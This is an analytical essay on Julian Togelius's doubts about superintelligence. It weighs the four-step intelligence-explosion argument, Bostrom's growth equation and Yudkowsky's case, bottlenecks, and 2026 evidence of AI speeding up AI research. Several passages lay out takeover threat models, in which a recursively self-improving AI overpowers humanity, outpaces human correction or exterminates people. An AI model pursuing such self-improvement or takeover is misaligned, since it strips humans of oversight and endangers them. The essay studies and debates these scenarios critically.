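# Julian Togelius's skepticism about superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

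## Togelius and the argument he disputes

Julian Togelius is a computer scientist who studies artificial intelligence (AI) and video games. He disputes the idea that AI will lead to superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human one in almost every field. This is supposed to happen through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still, until they far surpass people. Many AI researchers and heads of AI companies take this prospect seriously, and some think it could end in human extinction. Togelius thinks the idea rests on a mistaken picture of intelligence.

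Togelius is skeptical even though he considers current AI capable. In *Advice for young researchers*, a blog post from November 2026, he called AI agents "in some senses, superhuman" at coding and mathematics. He wrote that two years earlier they had been mediocre at coding and terrible at mathematics.

### From arcade games to open-ended learning

Togelius came to computer science from philosophy. His faculty page at NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, is titled *Julian Togelius* and lists a bachelor's degree in philosophy from Lund (2002), a master's in evolutionary and adaptive systems from Sussex (2003) and a doctorate in computer science from Essex (2007). The philosopher Giulio Amore also mentions a background in psychology in his review of Togelius's book, titled *Julian Togelius, Artificial General Intelligence* (Amore, 2025). As of late 2025, Togelius's home page,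 also titled *Julian Togelius*, listed him as a professor at NYU, director of its Game Innovation Lab, co-founder of the company modl.ai and head of AI at Nof1, where his team works on AI for financial markets. In November 2026 he wrote that he was moving to a new university and choosing the first members of a new lab from several hundred applicants.

Togelius began using video games as testbeds for AI in 2004. In his first doctoral paper, he put a neural network into a simple arcade game. His second, in which he evolved networks to play a racing game, won a best-paper award at a large conference. He recalled in *Apology for Video Games Research* (2022) that many people felt the prize should have gone to "serious" research. Since then he has worked on programs that generate game levels, programs that play the way people do, and general game playing, which means building one system that can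 play many games, including unfamiliar ones.

General game playing shows how narrow an impressive system can be. Researchers had used enormous amounts of computing to train networks that could play complex games such as StarCraft. In a May 2022 post, Togelius pointed out that a network trained on one video game is not necessarily good at another, or at a different level of the same game, or even at the same level with slight visual distortions.

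His proposed remedy is open-ended learning, which he described in *Brief statement of research vision* in July 2022. A program would generate game worlds, including their rules, to suit what the learning agents can already do and what would help them develop. Each agent would learn within its own lifetime, perhaps by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network step by step to reduce its errors. Over longer periods, the population would evolve through a process that keeps the agents diverse, so that they do not all learn the same thing. When the agents got stuck, people would supply new ideas through something like a game. Togelius thought that poor tasks and environments held AI agents back far more than poor learning algorithms did.

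In the same statement he wrote that he wanted *more general* AI rather than general intelligence, because he did not think an ability to solve every solvable task could exist. But he also wanted a virtual world "constantly creating itself", in which algorithms and people would work together and more general intelligence would evolve as a result. So he does not object in principle to AI that develops through feedback. He disputes how far people expect such a process to go and what they think it will produce.

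### The argument in four steps

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, argued in 1965 that machines could bring about an intelligence explosion. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). In the Lifeboat Foundation's longer extract, he adds that this machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

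Later writers filled the argument out. In its modern form it has four steps:

1. Intelligence is something a machine can have more of than any human.
2. Designing AI is one of the things intelligence does, so a smarter machine builds a smarter one.
3. The loop runs fast and far.
4. The result can overpower humanity.

Good's first two steps follow largely from his definition. A machine that beats everyone at *every* intellectual activity also beats everyone at designing machines, though this doesn't show that anyone could build one. Good supports the third step only with the word "unquestionably". He doesn't say how much better each machine would be than the one before, or how long each round would take, and a loop with small gains and long rounds would not look much like an explosion. The fourth step appears only in his condition that the machine be docile.

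The philosopher Nick Bostrom filled in much of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, proposed an equation for how quickly a system's intelligence would grow, and argued that a machine far enough ahead could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. He also argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so people should not count on a very intelligent machine being kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had been making the case since the 2000s, and Salvaggio credits him with popularizing the term "recursive self-improvement". Yudkowsky emphasized speed, arguing that machines could advance from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for anyone to correct a mistake.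 He expects that, by default, everyone will die.

Togelius summarizes the argument at the start of *Is Elden Ring an existential risk to humanity?* (2023). In his version, some AI system becomes smarter than any human, and because it is smarter than its makers, it can make itself smarter still. It then takes over the world, and it might exterminate people because it does not really care about them. His summary is fair, since it follows the four steps and adds only the AI's indifference as the reason a takeover could lead to extinction.

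Each step can fail on its own, with different consequences. If intelligence is not a single quantity, step 1 needs rewording, but a machine that was better than people at AI research specifically could still start the loop. If only step 3 fails, AI keeps improving AI, but slowly enough for people to follow and react. If only step 4 fails, a superintelligence exists but does not rule the world.

### What the terms mean

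People use the terms in this debate loosely. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gives common definitions in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as a human across a wide range of domains, and a superintelligence as one that far surpasses human cognitive abilities.

Togelius has used "AGI" more loosely than that. In his book, as Amore quotes it, AGI means software that can do a wide variety of things and is significantly more capable than the AI systems of the day. Its opposite is narrow AI, which does one thing or a few closely related things. Because this definition compares AGI to existing systems, the standard rises as they improve, and plenty of what AI agents do in late 2026 would have counted as AGI by the standard of 2024.

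By January 2025 he wanted people to drop the term "AGI". In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (2025) he offered the best definition he could: a system that can do perhaps 90% of the economically important tasks that don't require handling physical objects, with little instruction and at a speed, cost and quality competitive with an average human professional. But he then objected that the set of economically important tasks changes with technology. Copying manuscripts was skilled intellectual work before the printing press, and typesetting was a trade before desktop publishing, so on a literal reading humanity has already reached AGI several times. He conceded that fixing the list of tasks at a date, say January 2025, gives a workable definition, but a more ephemeral one than he would expect of such a famous concept.

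That concession matters because the four-step argument does not depend on the term "AGI". It requires a machine that is good at building AI, and a dated list of tasks is enough to test for one. His complaint is a much stronger objection to loose forecasts that "AGI" will arrive in some year than to the argument itself.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in steps 2 and 3, in which AI systems improve AI systems and the improved systems make the next improvements. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) describes it as models autonomously teaching themselves to be more efficient and capable. Salvaggio asks what exactly the "self" refers to. It may be one program that rewrites its own code, or a company whose current models help its staff build the next ones. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement fast enough to carry AI far past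 human ability in a short time, so recursive self-improvement can happen without an explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of the feedback from AI into AI research, describes how the loop might produce an explosion "under certain conditions".

### His writings and their targets

Togelius has made his case in pieces, over about four years:

- In July 2022 he published the research vision, with its denial that truly general intelligence could exist.
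- In November 2022, in *The Cult of Gai* (2022), he satirized the fear of superintelligence as a doomsday religion.
- In April 2023 he compared the danger from superintelligent AI with the danger from the video game Elden Ring.
- In August 2023, in *Analogies for thinking about intelligence as a quantity*, he questioned whether intelligence is the kind of thing that a machine could have without limit.
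- In November 2023, in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms* (2023), he wrote that he did not find the intelligence explosion believable and opposed laws that would restrict AI models in order to prevent it.
- In 2024 MIT Press published his short book *Artificial General Intelligence*, with a tenth chapter on AI as a threat to human existence.
- In January 2025 he called on people to stop using the term "AGI".
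- In November 2026, in his advice to young researchers, he wrote that an AI agent can take a research idea and return a finished paper, usually fairly solid and rather boring.

The November 2023 post links to three earlier posts on the intelligence explosion, most likely *The Cult of Gai*, the Elden Ring post and *Analogies*. All three date from the preceding twelve months and mention a machine that makes itself smarter. Togelius explained his disbelief in a single sentence, saying that a closer look at the scenario uncovers "very strong assumptions about what intelligence is and its role in the world". Those assumptions concern steps 1 and 4, not step 3, which is about the speed of the loop.

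Togelius names neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky in *The Cult of Gai*, in *Analogies*, or in his posts on regulation and AGI, and he opens the Elden Ring post without attributing the argument to anyone. The closest he comes is the cult's unnamed "charismatic leader", who puts the chance that humanity will cease to exist above 99%. Many readers will think of Yudkowsky, whose forecasts are about that bleak, but Togelius doesn't make the connection himself. He does name other people in the post on AGI, where he mentions Sam Altman of OpenAI as someone who says that AGI is near and praises Dario Amodei of Anthropic for avoiding the term. His target on superintelligence is therefore a general view, and comparing his objections with what Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote means reconstructing a debate he has mostly not had with them directly.

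The book may be an exception, but this account of its tenth chapter relies on Amore's review, which mentions neither man. According to Amore, Togelius completely rejects the possibility that a malicious AI system could cause human extinction. He argues that stories like the *Terminator* films are about agentic systems, meaning software that chooses and takes actions over many steps to pursue a goal, and that "building agentic systems is a choice". Someone would also have to give such a system complete control over launching nuclear weapons. Amore reports nothing from the chapter about recursive self-improvement.

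In his post on regulation, Togelius spelled out the practical consequences of the dispute. Governments can track the uranium, specialized centrifuges and thousands of people needed to make a nuclear bomb, he argued, but AI takes matrix multiplication, which any computer can do. Any law that really held back AI would therefore have to police what people do on their own machines, which he found "absolutely horrible". He preferred to regulate products, such as software for credit scoring or cancer diagnosis, rather than the underlying techniques. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than he makes it, since a laptop can do the arithmetic but cannot train one of the largest models in any useful time. But his conclusion depends mostly on his view of the threat, and someone who accepted all four steps of the argument might think even a very intrusive law justified.

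Togelius does see dangers in AI. On his blog, he favored legislation on qualified human oversight of AI systems, along with mechanisms to keep power from concentrating (Togelius, 2025). He called the loss of jobs the really big issue. NYU Tandon's *AGI's ETA* reports his view that the greater risk is a society that hands so much of its thinking to AI that it leaves "very little room for human excellence".

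Togelius makes three independent claims about superintelligence. The first is that the word has no clear meaning, because intelligence is a mixed set of abilities rather than a single quantity. The second is that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. The third is that greater ability alone would not lead to a takeover, since people would first have to build a system that acts on its own and then give it the means to take over.

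## Whether intelligence is one quantity that a machine could have more of

People who expect superintelligence often talk about intelligence as if it were a single quantity, like height. Yudkowsky writes on his website that technology will soon break the "upper bound on intelligence" that humans have set for tens of thousands of years. This claim makes sense only if minds can be ranked by intelligence.

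In an August 2023 post, Togelius asked whether intelligence is like mass, speed, color, or funniness. Mass has a simple definition that does not depend on any organism or machine, and a thing can have any amount of it. Speed needs a direction, and going north rules out going south. Color has several independent components, each with a maximum. People roughly agree on which jokes are funnier, but if the best joke you know scores 10, it is hard to imagine one that scores 100. Togelius did not choose among these comparisons. He admitted to being confused and concluded only that it is "very questionable" to treat intelligence as an unbounded number that means the same thing for every organism and machine.

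In *Complementary Intelligence*, Togelius (2026) settles on describing kinds of intelligence as vectors, which have a direction as well as a length. Human intelligence, large language models and classic planning programs each point in a different direction, and going further in one may bring little progress in the others. On when AI will surpass human intelligence, he writes that "it did so long time ago, many times, and it never will". Machines passed people long ago at calculation and factual recall, but he thinks it extremely unlikely that any machine will have exactly the human mixture of abilities.

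### Intelligence tests

Psychologists do have a single number, the general factor, or *g*. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use factor analysis to look for a few hidden variables that could account for this. In the simplest version, *g* is the only hidden variable, and a person's score on each test is their *g* multiplied by a number specific to that test (its loading), plus a remainder that *g* does not explain.

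Togelius objected in January 2025 that the general factor of intelligence, *g*, is only the result of factor analysis on tests that psychologists invented, and that different tests would yield a different measure. That is true in principle but seems to matter less than he suggests. In *Just one g* (2004), Wendy Johnson and colleagues compared the general factors from three sets of tests taken by the same adults and found them almost perfectly correlated. Togelius could reply that all three sets contained the same sort of test. In his book, he makes a similar complaint about the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides intelligence into about ten broad abilities that all correlate with *g*. Amore reports that Togelius finds the theory too narrow because it leaves out how people manage their relationships and their own bodies. The psychologist Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences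 covers these, but Togelius thinks it lacks scientific rigor and may include abilities peripheral to intelligence.

In the 2023 post he conceded that Cattell–Horn–Carroll is arguably the dominant theory, and that theories with more independent intelligences have less evidence behind them. So *g* describes a real pattern among people, but that pattern need not extend to machines, which did not get their abilities from a human brain and a human childhood. An IQ test ranks people against each other, so its scale does not run far above the human range, and even someone who answered every question correctly could not score 500.

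### Other animals and every possible problem

Human intelligence seems general to humans, but Togelius writes in his book that from the perspective of animal cognition it would look like "yet another idiosyncratic set of cognitive abilities" that evolved for survival in a particular niche. In the January 2025 post he notes that people are bad at some things even compared with a raven, a cuttlefish or a Commodore 64, a home computer from the 1980s. He argues that people rarely notice this because they have built a world where they mostly face problems they can handle. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also question whether humans are truly general, and call AGI a flawed concept even in its most coherent form.

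Togelius also uses the No Free Lunch theorem to rule out AGI in the most literal sense, a system that solves every possible problem within a fixed time. The theorem shows that no problem-solving method does better on average than random guessing if every possible problem counts equally, because a method's losses on some problems cancel its gains on others.

The AI researcher François Chollet had used the same theorem in 2017 to argue that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky answered him with an example about coin flips in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, then even after a thousand heads in a row the next flip is still 50-50, and no forecaster can beat guessing. But the real world has patterns. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula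 for learning from repeated trials, puts the chance of heads after M heads and N tails at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a chance of 1/6. With enough flips, the rule's estimate approaches any fixed bias in the coin. A person can also learn a fixed bias, and can spot strictly alternating heads and tails, which the rule would miss.

So methods can be roughly ranked by how general they are, as long as the world has some order. Yudkowsky wrote that humans solve a much more general problem than octopuses do, "which is why we can walk on the Moon and the octopus can't".

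This is a good answer to Chollet but a weaker one to Togelius, who used the theorem only against a solver of literally everything. He also doubted that the space of all possible problems has much to do with the problems humans care about. He could add that people walked on the Moon by bringing their own air, which fits his point about living in a world built to suit them. But an octopus could not have built the spacesuit. The ability to make a strange environment livable is a fair candidate for what "general" means, and humans have far more of it than any other animal.

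### A formula for general intelligence

The best-known attempt to turn generality into a number comes from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. After examining more than 70 earlier definitions, they proposed in 2007 that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes theirs as one of the closest to a consensus. They call the measure universal intelligence, and its formula is:

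Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which includes the rules for earning rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate.

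Nobody can calculate this number, because no general procedure can find the shortest program. The formula also ignores how long an agent takes, so an agent that would need a billion years to choose a move can score as well as a quick one. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, proposed a practical version with three changes:

- They replaced the shortest program with the length of whatever description the tester has, plus a penalty for environments that take long to run.
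- They gave the agent a fixed time budget, which it could divide between practicing and being scored.
- They estimated the sum by drawing random games from a game description language, a code for writing down rules. The more games the agent plays, the more accurate the estimate.

They also defended giving simple games more weight, arguing that one can doubt the general intelligence of a math genius who cannot tie his shoes.

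This is hard to reconcile with what Togelius wrote later. The 2011 paper states that Legg and Hutter's definition agrees well with many informal ones, and that its own test would put very different agents "all on the same scale". Twelve years later he wrote that technical definitions such as universal intelligence seem "hopelessly far" from how people normally use the word. He seems to have changed his mind, though the 2011 paper already contained the outline of his later objection. Schaul and colleagues conceded that limiting the environments introduces a bias, and that a narrow game language would test some skills more thoroughly than others, which means that whoever writes the language influences which agents count as intelligent.

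Yudkowsky's definition is close to Legg and Hutter's. He calls intelligence efficient cross-domain optimization, meaning how well an agent steers events toward the outcomes it wants, across many kinds of problem, for the resources it uses. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a looser definition, the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. Patel (2026) recounts in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that someone asked him whether this made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. The stricter definitions can handle this case because Legg and Hutter compare agents in the same environments, where none starts with more power, and Yudkowsky takes resources into account.

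### Being ahead on everything

Any single score has to weigh abilities against each other, and the weights can decide who wins. Here is an invented example, with three systems and three abilities:

| System | Scores on the three abilities | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 2, 5 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| B | 4, 8, 6 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| C | 10, 9, 7 | 9.2 | 8.8 |

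Whether A is "more intelligent" than B depends on the weights, and Togelius is right that nature doesn't determine them. But C is better than both A and B on all three abilities, so it comes out ahead under any positive weights. Likewise, an agent that earned more reward than a human in every environment would have a higher universal intelligence, however anyone measured simplicity.

Bostrom defines superintelligence as something close to dominance, a large lead over people in virtually all domains of interest, which does not require a single scale. The vector picture does not rule it out either, since C is ahead on every component even though B and C point in different directions. Togelius's "it never will" holds only if surpassing humans means having exactly the human mixture of abilities, and more of it. In the same 2026 post, he writes that people do not want AI that "has all the capabilities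 we have, and is better at all of them". I think this is a large concession, because he treats such a machine as undesirable rather than meaningless.

Bostrom also divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing one. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* likewise counts a well-coordinated group as one agency. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. Togelius's objection is strongest against this last form, because "smarter" is the word in dispute. It barely applies to a speed superintelligence, which would have the human mixture of abilities and get more done in an hour.

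### Who chooses the list

Togelius can still answer Bostrom by asking who decides what the "domains of interest" are and how many exceptions "virtually all" allows. Suppose the example had a fourth ability, on which B scores 8 and C scores 1. With equal weights, C would still win by 6.75 to 6.5, but B would win if the fourth ability got more than about 28% of the weight and the others shared the rest equally. An AI company might list coding and mathematics, while Togelius's January 2025 list of things that might count as thinking includes falling in love, making a carbonara and being a good friend.

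That was also his complaint about the "economic definition" of AGI, whose list of important tasks changes as technology does. Togelius considered two ways to rescue the definition. One was to fix the list at a date, and the other was to require the system to do today's tasks and every task that becomes important after it arrives. He rejected the second as untestable, because people would have to wait decades to find out whether a system qualified. He gave the example of Jesus, who might have been a capable carpenter but could not have known that people would one day need software engineers.

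Togelius has a higher opinion of *Levels of AGI*, a paper Legg co-wrote that rates performance and generality separately. Its performance levels run from "emerging" through "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult) to "superhuman" (better than everyone). A chess program can therefore be superhuman but narrow, while a chatbot is general but only emerging. The separate ratings distinguish two things that the word "intelligence" combines, though someone must still choose which tasks to test. Togelius wrote that he and Legg agree that AGI is hard to define, but disagree about whether that is a reason to stop using the term.

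Legg and Hutter also co-wrote the more recent *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which defines superintelligence as superhuman ability across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. As a rough standard, the system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and take perhaps a tenth of the time. Because people become more capable as their tools improve, the paper limits these hypothetical experts to the technology of 2010. This is much like Togelius's dated list, except that it holds the human competition fixed instead of the tasks.

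Definitions like these are clear enough for us to recognize a machine that far exceeds the threshold, though sensible people could disagree about borderline cases. Togelius has a good case against treating intelligence as a single number, but his case that "superintelligence" has no meaning is much weaker.

### Whether AI abilities rise together

A machine could be ahead of people on everything in theory and still be very unlikely in practice. Much depends on whether AI systems that improve at one thing also improve at others. Several researchers have looked for a general factor in AI models, using scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions:

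- *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a single factor of general ability across benchmarks, with some extra overlap between two tests that both rely on knowledge.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on 10 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation.
- *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one component accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. In a slightly larger set of tests every correlation was positive, but the one between a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge was only 0.04.
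- *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier work with average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 between tests. In one model, a factor that its authors named "Artificial General Ability" weighed heavily on every benchmark.

*AI Cartography* (2026) notes that many leaderboards naively treat abilities as wholly separate. If they were, these correlations would be close to zero. Togelius's comparison with speed, where going north rules out going south, would suggest that some should even be negative. On these tests, however, progress in one ability usually comes with progress in the others.

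The results are less informative about how AI compares with people. They may partly reflect similarity between the tests, as *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* acknowledges. More importantly, they compare AI models only with other AI models. If every model were very good at algebra and very bad at video games, and each new model were slightly better at both, the general factor would be strong even though every model was still very bad at video games.

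AI abilities are uneven compared with people's. In April 2026 Togelius wrote that language models were still "atrociously bad" at playing video games, except for well-known games with a lot of special software around the model. He added that a model's parameters do not change as people use it, so it has to keep notes instead of forming long-term memories. In November he found that AI agents could run good experiments and then write them up terribly. Genewein and colleagues also expect unevenness, and think the first AI to match the median human on most cognitive tasks will already be superhuman at many of them.

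Unevenness alone does not settle how capable a system is. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that we should expect a very capable AI to fail at some seemingly obvious tasks, and that an excellent result on one kind of task does not prove broad ability. Togelius's list of things that might count as thinking also included proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof does not show that Claude is a good friend or can make a carbonara, and Togelius had never said that a machine could not prove the hypothesis.

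AI's weak spots change, though. By Togelius's own account, AI agents went from terrible at mathematics to superhuman in some senses in two years. If all of AI's abilities keep improving, they will eventually all exceed human levels, and the slowest to improve will determine when. His view holds in practice only if AI permanently remains worse than humans at some abilities people care about. He suspects language models will need a quite different design to gain lasting memory, but he does not think the problem is unsolvable.

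## Whether AI that improves AI would lead to an explosion

Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion is a single equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort put into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply all the effort. As the system gets better at AI research, it supplies more of the effort, and after a point Bostrom calls the crossover, it supplies most of it. From then on, each improvement increases the effort that goes into the next one.

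This feedback does not guarantee an explosion, because recalcitrance can rise too. Write I for the system's intelligence, and suppose its optimization power is proportional to I. A simple version of the equation is then dI/dt = I^r, where r stands for the returns on effort. Starting from I = 1:

| r | Recalcitrance when I quadruples | I at time 1 | I at time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Doubles | 2.25 | 36 |
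| 1 | Stays the same | 2.7 | About 22,000 |
| 1.5 | Halves | 4 | Infinite since time 2 |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so the last row only means that growth would continue until something outside the model stopped it. At time 1 the three systems are still fairly close together, so it would be hard to tell from the start of a curve which system it belonged to.

In Bostrom's own worked example, intelligence explodes, doubling in 7.5 months and becoming infinite at 18, as the philosopher David Thorstad reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). The example assumes that people alone would double the machine's intelligence every 18 months, that the machine starts out contributing as much effort as they do, and that recalcitrance, the difficulty of finding the next improvement, halves whenever intelligence doubles. The outcome depends largely on the last assumption. If recalcitrance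 stays constant instead, the machine's intelligence takes more than 13 years to grow a thousandfold.

### Yudkowsky's case for high returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked what returns an AI would get from using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. His main evidence that the returns would be high comes from human evolution. Over a few million years, natural selection made an ape's brain three or four times as large. This did not take exponentially more selection pressure, as it would have if each improvement had been much harder to find than the last. Humans can also do vastly more than chimpanzees. Yudkowsky concluded that the returns on better brain design do not fall steeply between chimpanzees and humans.

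Evolution also got these results without the kind of feedback Good had in mind, since early humans did not use their improved brains to redesign their brains. An AI could use its improved intelligence to redesign itself.

This is decent evidence that brains somewhat better than a chimpanzee's were easy to evolve. It is weaker evidence about AI research, where people have already used many of the easy ideas. Natural selection may also have favored intelligence more strongly once tools and language made it more useful, in which case the effort did increase.

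### What "improvement" means

Togelius has not answered this argument in terms of growth rates. He discussed the intelligence explosion for about four minutes in an interview recorded in March 2022 for the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. His most detailed written objections are in the Elden Ring post of April 2023.

Togelius proposed dropping the words "intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" and seeing what was left of the argument. People would then have to explain which systems can improve themselves, how, and how much. "What does improvement mean here?" he asked. He accepted that someone could set up a language model to train on its own output, and that it would in some sense be improving itself. But he found it very unclear how much the model would improve this way, or whether it would get better at anything worth worrying about. He added that computer viruses have long been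 able to change parts of themselves to avoid detection.

He also compared some arguments about superintelligence to ontological arguments for the existence of God, which start from a definition of God and conclude that God exists. The comparison is fair to Good's argument, which also starts from a definition, but less fair to Yudkowsky's argument from evolution, which relies on evidence about the world.

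Togelius complains more generally that people show that a system has one property, argue that a different property would be dangerous, and call both "intelligence". He did not apply this to Bostrom's equation, dI/dt = I^r, but the equation also uses I for both what improves and the ability to improve it. If intelligence is many abilities, these may be different things. For example, a model could become much better at translation without getting any better at inventing training methods.

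The best reply lets I stand only for ability at AI research. The equation then makes sense without a general quantity of intelligence, and the loop can still run. How much other abilities grow depends on how much of the progress carries over. Suppose research ability grows as in the middle row of the table, and some other ability gains only 1% as much. By time 10, research ability has grown about 22,000-fold and the other ability about 220-fold. If nothing carries over, the result is a superhuman AI researcher that falls short of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, though people could still tell it to work on whatever it was bad at.

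One of Togelius's thought experiments supports this reply. He imagined the smartest person you know thinking ten times faster, with ten times the long-term memory. He expected this person to ace an IQ test and probably be a very good programmer, but he was not sure anything would be qualitatively different. A very good programmer who thinks ten times faster would be enough to speed up AI research considerably.

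### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Thorstad reaches a skeptical conclusion without relying on any of this. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that AI may come close to the human level, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow.

Ordinary growth is too slow for an explosion. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that even doubling every two years would take twenty years. Most advocates therefore assume that the percentage rate itself keeps rising, and they need it to keep rising while intelligence grows by several orders of magnitude. But fast growth often stops. World population rose so quickly in the twentieth century that a well-known model from 1960 predicted it would become infinite by 2026. It is now projected to level off at around 11 billion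 by 2100.

He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but to less than one by the 2000s. Computer hardware kept doubling in capacity about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. The industry had to use far more labor and money to keep up the pace, which in Bostrom's terms means that recalcitrance rose.

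Moore's law is a good example for both sides, though. Progress stayed exponential for decades because effort grew as fast as difficulty. An AI that does research brings more effort to the problem every time it improves, and companies can run many copies of it. So declining productivity prevents an explosion only if ideas get harder to find faster than effort grows. Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, and argues that Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers have not met it. He does not claim to have shown that an explosion is impossible.

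### Bottlenecks

The slowest part of research can also limit how much AI speeds up the whole. Suppose AI does 80% of the work in a research project ten times faster, while the other 20% takes as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days would now take 8 + 20 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the AI did its share instantly, the other 20 days would remain, so the project could never go more than five times faster.

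OpenAI expects something like this. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company wrote that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. It named computing power as another limit. Output figures can therefore be misleading. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, points out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research. Still, if the code is as good as it used to be, every model he tried implies that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done.

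But AI may take over the remaining 20% too. If AI made 99% of the work ten times faster, the project would go about nine times faster. If it made that 99% a hundred times faster, the project would go about 50 times faster. A bottleneck can hold progress back for years and then disappear fairly suddenly. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision, and some of the ratings behind the figure come from Claude.

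The remaining 20% also includes only what AI research requires. An AI that is very bad at most video games can still write training code. Computing power is a harder limit to overcome, because an experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week will need them no matter how fast the AI thinks. Better algorithms can reduce the computing power that experiments need, but someone has to find them first.

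### What researchers measured in 2026

The best evidence of a loop so far comes from METR. For eleven weeks from August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

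METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

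Outsiders cannot check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement) that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. That is unfortunate, since Thorstad and Mowshowitz would most need to argue about bottlenecks. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

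In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. A model's abilities depend on both computing power and algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithms sped up, algorithmic progress would have to triple for total progress to double. Cotra assumes that algorithmic progress has sped up two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic employees informally report about twelve times.

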